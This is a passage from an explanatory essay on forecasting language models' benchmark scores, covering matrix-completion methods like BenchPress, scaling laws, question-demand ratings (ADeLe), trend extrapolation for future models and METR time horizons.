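For a model with a true score of 72 per cent, a random sample of about 43 questions has a median error of 4.6 points, the same as BenchPress. BenchPress is therefore worth using mainly where running even 43 questions is difficult. Its large errors also appear to be worse than those from sampling. The 90 per cent intervals around its forecasts are about 27 points wide, compared with about 21 for the average of 50 random questions.

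### Asking a language model for the forecast

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave the same task to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model. For each hidden score, they showed GPT-5.5 the known scores of the model being predicted and the results of five similar models. When neutral labels replaced the names of models and benchmarks, its median error was 4.70 points, close to BenchPress's 4.63. With the real names, the error fell to 3.50.

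The names could have helped GPT-5.5 use information about what each benchmark tests and what each model is good at, which is legitimate for a forecaster. But all the scores were public, so GPT-5.5 may also have recalled some of them, which wouldn't help with a benchmark nobody has run. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so 3.5 points is probably too optimistic for new models.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to predict test scores. They gave it no other scores, only a written description of each test with the test's name removed. They collected 2,290 descriptions and results from research papers, all for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They included results published after GPT-5's training data ended, so that it could not have seen those results in training.

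GPT-5's mean error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 on those from 2025, so it wasn't relying only on memory. Always predicting the average score in the test set gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. This simple baseline is demanding because a real forecaster wouldn't know the average in advance. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students made 20 forecasts each from the same kind of description. Their mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average.

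An error of almost 15 points is too large for most decisions about a model. But Park and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at ranking two parts of a benchmark by difficulty than at predicting exact scores. A researcher who has ten ideas for a test but can build only two could use such forecasts to drop the ones likely to be too easy.

### Newly released models

When scores are hidden at random, predicting them tests interpolation, because the table still contains other scores from the same models and from models released around the same time. In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos forecast the scores of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, using for each a table of only earlier models. They then revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the new model's scores, chosen at random.

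The median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But these figures include every revealed score as a forecast with zero error, so part of the fall would happen even if forecasts of the remaining scores did not improve. This effect is largest for models with few published scores, as these four examples show.

| New model | Published scores | 1 revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
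|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores. When ten are revealed, their errors count as zero, so the median of the 21 errors is the smallest error among the 11 predicted scores. We can therefore learn very little about the typical forecast from its median error of half a point. The ten zeros affect the median much less for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose median errors with ten revealed scores were 4.2 and 5.7 points.

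Knowing five scores instead of one seems to help a great deal, since the error falls by half and five zeros among 30 or 40 errors can't explain a drop that large. The improvement from five to ten is probably small. The test also doesn't compare BenchPress with a reference predictor, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from BenchPress and how much from knowing the new model's average standing.

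The choice of which benchmarks to run has a similar problem. The researchers searched for the five that best predict all the others and got a median error of 3.93 points with a set that includes graduate-level science questions, competitive programming and visual puzzles. A set restricted to cheap benchmarks had a median error of 4.55 points. The researchers again counted known scores as perfect forecasts, and they chose and tested both sets on the same table. The two errors therefore show how well five benchmarks can summarise that table, and the researchers say that anyone with a different table should repeat the search.

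### When to trust a forecast

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why some forecasts are better than others, partly by removing information from the table and checking whether the error rose. On the benchmark side, forecasts were more accurate when

- the scores of different models were close together,
- many models had taken the benchmark, and
- the table included another benchmark with strongly correlated scores.

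BenchPress was more accurate for models with many known scores and for those whose pattern of results was very similar to at least one other model's. It also predicted the newest third of models better when the researchers fitted it to the middle third than to the oldest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and high-scoring models were easier to predict than others.

That last result differs from the failure of fitted rules on stronger models in the previous section because this table already contained models of similar strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos advise against relying on BenchPress for a model with no close neighbour in the table, as would be the case for a breakthrough model.

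Removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect, and neither did removing all benchmarks on the same topic. Scores help predict each other when they move together, whether or not they share a developer or topic. The evidence about developers is not conclusive, though, because one of the two tests only just missed a strict threshold for significance.

They then trained a second predictor to estimate how far off each forecast would be. It predicts larger errors when different forecasting methods disagree or when the table has little relevant data, such as for a benchmark that few models have taken. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of forecasts with the lowest predicted errors, and 3.1 points for the 60 per cent with the lowest.

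Knowing which forecasts are reliable may be more useful in practice than knowing their average accuracy. A developer with 40 benchmarks to run could skip those with reliable forecasts and spend the time on the rest. They would still have to run any benchmark where a rare large miss would be dangerous, because the median error can be low even when a few errors are large.

### How many abilities does a forecast need?

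Before BenchPress, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which also predict one benchmark from others. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size or the computing power used to train it. The observational version replaces size with a few principal components of the model's scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks. It then fits a separate S-shaped curve to predict each new score from those components.

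Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied Ruan's method to their own table, using the eight benchmarks with the most scores and filling in the gaps. Its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. This isn't a fair test of Ruan's method, which was designed for tables with almost no gaps. The BenchPress researchers accept that it is more suitable for predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker ones.

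Kearns argues that principal components are a poor measure of ability because they mix up what a model can do, how large it is, and the quirks of each test. Kearns instead proposes the structured capabilities model, in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, abilities influence scores, and each benchmark has its own error term for oddities such as unusual instructions. The structured capabilities model includes five abilities instead of one or two.

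To compare the two, Kearns left out one of the 19 problem sets at a time and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on the missing set, using only the lowest 80 per cent of scores, and tested how well it extrapolated to the top 20 per cent. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.156 for structured capabilities, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for a rule based on model size alone.

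Kearns's model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of the gap in the averages comes from a single set of puzzles about the order of events. There is good evidence that benchmark results predict a missing score better than model size does, but little so far that the extra structure in Kearns's model improves the forecast.

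Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) propose another statistical model, with more structure, in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They group language models into families, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, that share a design and training method. In their model, each family has its own starting level on several skills, and those skills improve with model size and training data in the same way in every family. Using 285 language models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks, they settled on four skills, which they link to maths, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning.

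Cai and colleagues chose four skills using a criterion that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises each extra parameter. The criterion improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four. This supports the view that models differ in more than general ability, but a better description of existing scores may not produce better forecasts. Several of the four skills are also correlated with one another, so fewer components could still reproduce most of the scores.

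The argument about bias and variance helps reconcile the answers of one, two, four and five abilities. The right number for forecasting depends on how much data there is to estimate each ability. Kearns had a complete table with more than 80,000 scores. With the BenchPress table, adding a third factor means estimating another 217 numbers from the same 2,604 scores, and in the experiments it made forecasts worse. A fuller table might well justify a third factor, even for the same models.

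### Is a two-number summary simple?

BenchPress is less simple than it sounds with only two factors. It uses three numbers for each model (an average and two factors) and four for each benchmark (an average, a spread and two weights). For 84 models and 133 benchmarks, that makes 784 numbers, or about one for every 3.3 scores, although the penalty stops the factors from varying freely. An index with one number per model and a curve for each benchmark would need 350.

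BenchPress is complex when judged by the information it uses, which is every score in the table. Someone had to run a benchmark to get each score, so a forecaster who uses BenchPress avoids running one more evaluation by relying on thousands of earlier ones. In the terms used at the start, it is an elaborate evaluation that needs little computation and little data from the new model.

It is simple in the way that matters for overfitting, because it lets models differ in only a few ways. It also shows how a simple rule and a fitted model can work together. An extremely strong penalty would remove the two factors and leave only the model's average standing, which is the simple rule with an error of 11.8 per cent. At the strength the researchers chose, the error is 7.8 per cent. This is close to the design that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested on the 20 data sets.

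On this task, a moderately complex prediction method beats both the simplest rules and a more flexible network, as long as the table includes similar AI models. This result fits the Bayesian reply to Gigerenzer better than it fits the claim that forecasters should throw information away. The less-is-more effect does appear in the number of factors, since a summary with few factors, which leaves out most of the differences between AI models, predicts better than one with more factors.

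All these methods forecast a single percentage for a whole benchmark. Two models can both score 70 per cent but fail on different questions, so someone with a particular task in mind needs a forecast for that task.

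## Predicting success on unfamiliar questions and tasks

The simplest way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar questions and tasks is to use its accuracy on familiar ones. A more detailed method uses a profile of the model's capabilities, but it depends on rating the demands of each new question.

### Accuracy on the line

An image classifier's accuracy on familiar data is often a very good predictor of its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues tested a wide range of classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on pairs of data sets, one familiar and one shifted. The shifted set might be a rebuilt copy of the original test or wildlife photographs from new camera sites. When they plotted each classifier's shifted accuracy against its original accuracy, the points for many of the shifts lay close to a straight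 line, whatever the classifier's design, amount of training data or length of training.

The line is straight only after a probit transform. This replaces an accuracy with the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve at which that share of the area lies to the left, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The forecaster then fits

probit(shifted accuracy) = a + b × probit(original accuracy)

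Take an invented shift where b is 1 and a is −0.6.

| Original accuracy (%) | Probit | Probit minus 0.6 | Forecast for shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 60 |
| 90 | 1.28 | 0.68 | 75 |
| 95 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 85 |
| 99 | 2.33 | 1.73 | 96 |

The shift lowers accuracy by 20 points for a classifier at 80 per cent, but by only 3 points for one at 99 per cent. Without the transform, a straight line through the first two rows would give the last classifier an accuracy of about 89 per cent instead of 96.

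Once the line is fitted, forecasting a new classifier's accuracy on the shifted data requires only its accuracy on the original data. But fitting the line means scoring several older classifiers on the shifted data, and the correct answers, or labels, needed to do that are often missing. In 2022, Christina Baek and colleagues found a way to fit the line without labels, which they called agreement on the line. Two classifiers' agreement is the share of cases to which they give the same answer, whether right or wrong. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. In the invented example, a pair that agrees on 90 per cent of the original images should agree on about 75 per cent of the shifted ones. Ten networks make 45 pairs, enough to fit the line and then use it to forecast a network's accuracy on the shifted data.

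Agreement on the line is an observed pattern, and Baek's team found it only among neural networks. Two networks could agree perfectly because they make the same mistakes.

The accuracy line also has exceptions. Miller's team found weak relations for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. In these cases, classifiers with similar scores on familiar data performed very differently on the new data. A new kind of model can also deviate from the line. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, did much better on shifted versions of ImageNet than the line for older models predicted.

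Damien Teney and colleagues later showed that the line can even slope downwards on real data. This can happen when the familiar data contains a shortcut. If most photographs of cows show grass, classifiers that rely more on grass score higher on the original test and lower on photographs of cows on beaches. Teney's team argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

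A model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data well when the same skills produce success on both. A forecaster who has no labels for the new data has to assume this is the case, or check the agreement between models for signs that it isn't.

### A language model on a new task

The accuracy line compares many models on two fixed data sets. Someone who wants to use one language model for a new task has the opposite problem, because the model is fixed and the task changes.

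Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. They converted up to 1,000 rows of each table into text and asked four language models, without giving them solved examples, to predict one column from the others, such as whether a patient has diabetes. They added 285 tasks to the 31 standard ones by choosing other columns to predict.

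They scored each task by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of cases with the outcome that a forecaster correctly flags against the share of cases without it that are wrongly flagged, as the cut-off for a "yes" falls. The area equals the chance that a random case with the outcome got a higher predicted probability than a random case without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose three people with diabetes get predictions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two people without it get 0.8 and 0.3. The person with diabetes has the higher prediction in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, and giving everybody the same probability scores 0.5.

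AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. Expected calibration error also depends on their size. To calculate it, researchers group predictions of similar size and compare each group's average prediction with how often the outcome occurred. If the predictions in a group average 0.8 and the outcome occurs in 70 per cent of cases, the gap is 0.1. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

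Success on one task was a poor guide to success on another, even within the same table. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, differences between tables accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while differences between columns of the same table accounted for the other 81 per cent. A company that tests a model on three columns of its customer data therefore learns little about how well the model will do on a fourth.

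Part of the reason is that some columns are hard for any model to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data, the share that the tables explained rose to 53 per cent. So language models seem to be better at some subjects than others, but users can't rely on this to predict the actual accuracy on a new column.

The user could also ask the model how well it will do. Ren and colleagues gave each model a description of the task and asked it to predict its own AUROC, or to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1. The three weaker models' answers had little or no relation to their results. GPT-4o's answers had some relation to its results, so newer models may predict their own results more accurately still.

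The researchers got better predictions from a simple statistic, the standard deviation of each model's predicted probabilities on the unlabelled rows. A model that gives every patient a probability of about 0.6 can't separate the sick from the healthy, whereas one that gives half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.4, at least distinguishes between patients. Across the 31 standard tasks, this spread explained 60.5 per cent of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. For all four models, it beat the other seven measures they tried, including average performance on the table's other columns.

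GPT-4o-mini averaged an AUROC of 0.72 across all 316 tasks and 0.84 on those where its spread was at least 0.4. It still scored poorly on some tasks with a wide spread, since a model can be confident and wrong. The researchers recommend using spread to screen tasks, not to replace labelled tests.

They also described each set of predictions by 201 percentiles and fitted boosted decision trees to those percentiles. On tables the trees had not been trained on, this gave a somewhat tighter relation than the standard deviation alone, particularly for Llama, although the standard deviation already captured much of the signal.

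The same predictions are somewhat informative about individual cases, because predictions close to 0 or 1 were right more often. This pattern was strongest on tasks the model already did well. The probabilities were unreliable, with a median calibration error of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, and on many tasks they were almost all too high or almost all too low. Producing them also requires running the model on every case first.

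### Rating what a question demands

A forecast for a single question has to use information about that question. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates how much each question demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or above.

- Eleven cover general abilities, such as understanding text, logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and modelling other people's minds.
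- Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75 for a question with four equally plausible options.

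Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of it. The levels are meant to be logarithmic. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have a better than 95 per cent chance of including someone who gets the question right. By the same rule, about one person in four would get a level 1 question right, and about three in 100,000 would get a level 5 question right. In practice, the ratings are judgements. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it. Most five-year-olds pass, but the 2025 preprint suggests rating the test at level 4 for mind modelling.

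Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They call the resulting collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". One medical question got 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for social science. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

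GPT-4o was also one of the 15 language models whose success the researchers used the ratings to predict, so its blind spots could have affected the result. In the paper's supplement, they repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different developer, and the forecasts were almost as good.

### From ratings to a profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The ability is roughly the level at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B in natural science, 3,785 questions qualify, the ability is 4.3 and the average accuracy is 62 per cent. Adding enough copies of the hardest questions would lower the average below 40 per cent but leave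 the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

A model's capability profile consists of its 18 abilities. Unlike the general capability scores and factor models in the previous section, it doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, points out that a factor model can also miss an ability that every model in the table has, because that ability explains none of the differences between them.

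Ability estimates above 5 are less reliable. Few questions are at the top level, so the researchers assume that every model's success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20, and they give that point half of the total weight when they fit the curve.

The profile can explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scores 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 13.3 per cent on the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad test. People describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities respectively, while a typical hard OlymMATH problem requires about 4 and sometimes 5. The model also does slightly worse on GPQA, a science test, than on the easy version of OlymMATH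 (59.1 against 61.8 per cent). GPQA requires less reasoning but much more knowledge of natural and applied science.

The simplest way to turn a profile into a forecast is to compare each ability with the matching demand. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues try a formula that needs no training:

S = [ (1/19) · ( Σᵢ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)ʳ + gʳ ) ]^(1/r), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here aᵢ is the model's ability on scale i, dᵢ is the question's demand on that scale, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. The number r controls how much the weakest ability counts. Suppose there are only two scales and no guessing. An ability of 4.5 against a demand of 2 gives 0.92, and an ability of 2 against a demand of 5 gives 0.05. The ordinary average (r = 1) is 0.49, which is too high for a model that lacks an essential ability, whereas r = 0.25 gives a forecast of 0.27.

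That setting worked best of the three the researchers tried, with an AUROC of 0.757 averaged over the 15 models. This average and those below give more weight to stronger models. The abilities were estimated from the same questions used in the test, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the predictions would work on new questions.

### Withholding tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues make their main forecasts directly from a question's 19 numbers, without using the ability profile. For each model, they train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. One tree might first split the questions by whether they demand more than level 3 in logical reasoning, then split the harder ones by how easy they are to guess.

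The forest was compared with two other predictors that use the wording of the question. One is another random forest, based on GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to which other words tend to appear near them. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

The researchers ran three tests. In the easiest, the questions to predict came from the same tasks as the training questions. In the second, they withheld whole tasks from training, and in the third, they withheld whole benchmarks. The figures here come from the preprint, and the published version reports nearly identical figures for the demand ratings.

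| Forecast based on | Same tasks: AUROC (calibration error) | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

The demand ratings and the fine-tuned Llama rank questions equally well on familiar tasks, but the ratings' performance drops less as questions become less familiar. Although their AUROC on withheld tasks is only 0.02 higher than Llama's, their calibration error is less than a third as large, which matters to anyone using the predicted probabilities themselves.

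Average accuracy, the usual summary of a benchmark, gives every question the same probability of success and so has an AUROC of 0.5. Predictors based on embeddings do worse on withheld benchmarks, presumably because they learned which words went with easy questions in the old benchmarks, and those links failed or reversed in the new ones. For GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.40, so reversing their ranking of the questions would have given better predictions.

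Neither competing method is simple. Fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose success it predicted, while the forest on demand ratings took four seconds, not counting the one-time work of rating 16,108 questions. The comparison shows that a short, meaningful description of a question carries over better to unfamiliar questions and tasks than the question's wording does. We would have to compare this description with a shorter one to find out whether it needs all 19 numbers.

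### One difficulty rating

The researchers added that comparison in the published version. They asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and trained a random forest on this rating alone. With so few possible inputs, the forest's predictions are little more than the model's success rate at each level of difficulty. The supplement also contains tests that leave out some of the 19 ratings. All the figures below are AUROCs.

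| Forecast based on | Same tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| One difficulty rating, with a detailed rubric | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All 19, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| All 19, random forest | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

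The full set scores highest in every column, with a clear lead on familiar tasks. On withheld benchmarks, where a forecaster most needs help, the single five-point rating achieves about 80 per cent of the full set's improvement over average accuracy (0.199 out of 0.247). It also scores slightly higher there than the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had read every question (0.699 against 0.692).

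The calibration error on withheld benchmarks is about 0.09 with the single rating and about 0.04 with the full set. So the extra ratings improve the accuracy of the predicted probabilities more than the ranking alone suggests.

The full set of ratings also helps more for some models than for others. With benchmarks withheld, it beats the single rating by 0.83 to 0.73 for GPT-4o and by 0.82 to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-405B. For the six reasoning models, its average lead is only about 0.015, and the single rating is slightly ahead for the two largest DeepSeek-R1-Distilled models. With 20 benchmarks, differences this small could easily be chance. But the reasoning models are the closest of the 15 to today's strongest systems, and the case for describing each question in detail is weak for them.

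Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop on withheld benchmarks to gaps in the data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and few of the questions are hard enough to separate the best models' successes from their failures. If that is right, more varied and harder questions should improve the detailed forecasts for reasoning models. This prediction fits the bias-variance argument, since 19 ratings can combine in far more ways than 20 benchmarks can cover.

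Six ratings predict success on withheld benchmarks almost as well as 19 do. They cover knowing what one doesn't know, unguessability, formal science, abstraction, logical reasoning and finding relevant information. The researchers picked the six by their importance in forests trained on all the benchmarks, including those they later withheld, so the figure of 0.742 is probably slightly too high. When they added ratings one at a time in order of importance, accuracy on withheld material levelled off after about eight. The most useful ratings also differed between families of models, and the researchers advise against fixing a short list from one set of benchmarks.

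The one-line version of the difficulty rating predicted better than the detailed rubric in all three tests, a small less-is-more effect. The rubric lists the kinds of thinking and knowledge that make a question hard and illustrates each level. Perhaps the rubric draws attention to what people find hard, while a language model asked for its own impression relies on what language models find hard.

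GPT-4o's impression of a question's difficulty predicts success better than most people's. According to the supplement, a study by Nicholas Carlini found that human forecasts of which questions GPT-4 would get right were only marginally better than chance. GPT-4o's rating has an advantage over those forecasts, because the forest converts it into a probability using thousands of the target model's past results.

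### An average or an explanation

An accuracy line fitted to enough older models can forecast that a new model will get 75 per cent on shifted data, but a hospital can't use it to identify which quarter of the cases will go wrong. The hospital could use demand ratings to rank the cases by risk before running the model, and send the riskiest tenth to a doctor. With an AUROC of 0.75, the ranking would still be wrong for one in four pairs made up of a success and a failure.

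The ratings can also produce a forecast of the overall score, which is the mean of the predicted probabilities. But a low calibration error across many benchmarks doesn't guarantee a good forecast for each one, because predictions that are 10 points too high on one benchmark and 10 points too low on another can cancel out.

The two methods also need different data. Fitting the line requires several models, with either their scores on both data sets or the agreement between their answers, which can be measured without labels. The ratings method needs only one model, but that model has to answer thousands of questions, and another model has to rate each new question. A reduced ADeLe set of 6,179 questions gives profiles similar to those from the full set.

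Only the ratings can be used to explain why a model failed. Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. For example, they say that lowering the small DeepSeek model's quantitative ability to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, while lowering it to 1 would greatly reduce the score. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing one ability and leaving the rest alone. The demands also tend to rise together. Abstraction has a correlation above 0.8 with two other scales, so when a model fails a question that is high on all three, the ratings can't be used to tell which one was responsible. Nor does a successful forecast show that the explanation is right, because six ratings predict nearly as well as 19 and would give a different list of reasons.

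A single difficulty rating shows only that the question was hard. A developer deciding whether to improve a model's knowledge or its reasoning needs the profile, even where the simpler forecast is just as accurate.

Some failures will remain unpredictable however the question is described. A model that guesses at random will still get a quarter of four-option questions right on average, and many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, got 84 per cent of the questions right, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they built the first version in early 2025. When a model gets nearly every question right, there are few failures to show what is hard for it. The scales would need levels well above 5, and new questions at those levels, before researchers could learn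 much about such a model from them.

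## Predicting models that do not exist yet

A forecaster predicting how next year's best model will score on a benchmark has no sample of its answers and no results for it on other benchmarks, so nearly all the methods in the last three sections are unavailable. With only the record of earlier models to go on, the forecaster can extrapolate the trend in the benchmark's scores, extrapolate a trend in general capability and convert the result into a score, or ask an expert.

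### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six versions of the first two options in February 2025. Each version starts from either the future model's release date or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. One-step methods fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score directly from that input. Two-step methods first fit a line that predicts a measure of general capability from the input, then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from capability. The measure of capability is either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or the Chatbot Arena rating.

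Each method forecast three successive groups of the 38 models using data from the older models. The table shows the root mean squared error in percentage points for frontier models, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Intermediate step | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chat ratings | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| General capability score | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Going from release date through the general capability score removes about a third of the error of using the date alone. The extra step looks like added complexity, but it doesn't make the curve any more flexible. Write σ for the S-shaped curve:

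capability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

Substituting the first line into the second gives score = σ(ec × date + ed + f). The one-step method fits the same kind of curve, with one number for its steepness and one for its position, so the two methods differ only in the data that determine those numbers. The one-step method uses frontier models' scores on a single benchmark, which may be few. In the two-step method, the line uses a measure that pools several benchmarks or many users' votes, and the S-shaped curve uses every model, including the weak ones. This lowers variance while adding little bias, as pooling related products did for the winners of the M5 sales contest.

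The ranking of the six methods is much less certain than it looks in the table. Few models are on the frontier at any time, some of the test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers skipped any period without a frontier model. With so few forecasts, one large miss can change a method's rank. For example, four misses of 5 points and one of 20 give a root mean squared error of 10, compared with 5 without the large miss. The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be due to chance.

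The error of 19.7 for compute and chat ratings is odd, because chat ratings predicted well when the researchers tested the second step separately on all models. In that test, the error was 8.0 points for ratings, compared with 6.8 for the capability score, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. One or two badly predicted frontier models may be responsible. The researchers also defined the frontier separately for date and compute, so the two columns may not cover the same models.

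None of the six methods simply repeats the last frontier score, so the backtest can't show how much any trend improves on that baseline.

Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date predicts as well as compute because it stands in for several things that improve together, including algorithms and the size of training runs. Their compute figures cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later training and computation spent on reasoning. Release dates are also public, whereas companies no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models. For their real forecasts, the researchers therefore used release date to predict a model's chat rating, and the rating to predict its score. This method was second best in the backtest, but they chose it because almost every frontier model has a chat rating.

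### The forecasts for January 2026

They made forecasts for three benchmarks of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real bug reports from open-source software and runs tests on its repairs. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems.

An agent's score depends on both the model and its set-up. The basic set-up gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and at most 50 messages. Optimised set-ups may add special prompts or extra attempts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the basic set-up solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and the best public set-up solved 62 per cent, so the researchers made separate forecasts for basic and optimised set-ups.

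| Forecast for January 2026 | Basic set-up | Optimised set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | none |

SWE-bench Verified allows the clearest check because so many developers published scores on it. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was among the best models in January 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 per cent with its own set-up, so the optimised forecast was about 6 points too high. The same model scored about 74 per cent on the leaderboard that the benchmark's makers run with a minimal, command-line-only agent. The basic forecast was about 20 points below that, although this agent isn't identical to the one that Pimpale's team used.

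The forecasts put the two set-ups 33 points apart, but the actual gap was about 7. Newer models seem to depend much less on the software around them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their trend was based mostly on models without training in step-by-step reasoning and might prove too cautious.

Even so, the trend-based forecast was far more accurate than assuming no change. The best public score in spring 2025 was about 64 per cent, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread. Using that figure as the forecast would have missed the optimised score by 17 points, nearly three times the error of the trend-based forecast.

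According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests lower the highest score a model can reach honestly, but the S-shaped curve in the forecast keeps rising towards 100, so forecasts near the top tend to be too high. Leaked problems, however, raise scores. A miss of 6 points is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about how well the method predicts programming ability.

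The RE-Bench forecast, which relied on scores from eight models, is hard to fault because almost any outcome would fit it. The researchers expected agents to match the human experts around December 2026, but their 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Time horizons

A percentage can't rise above 100, so any upward trend in a benchmark score has to end. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

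METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

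GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50 per cent horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length.

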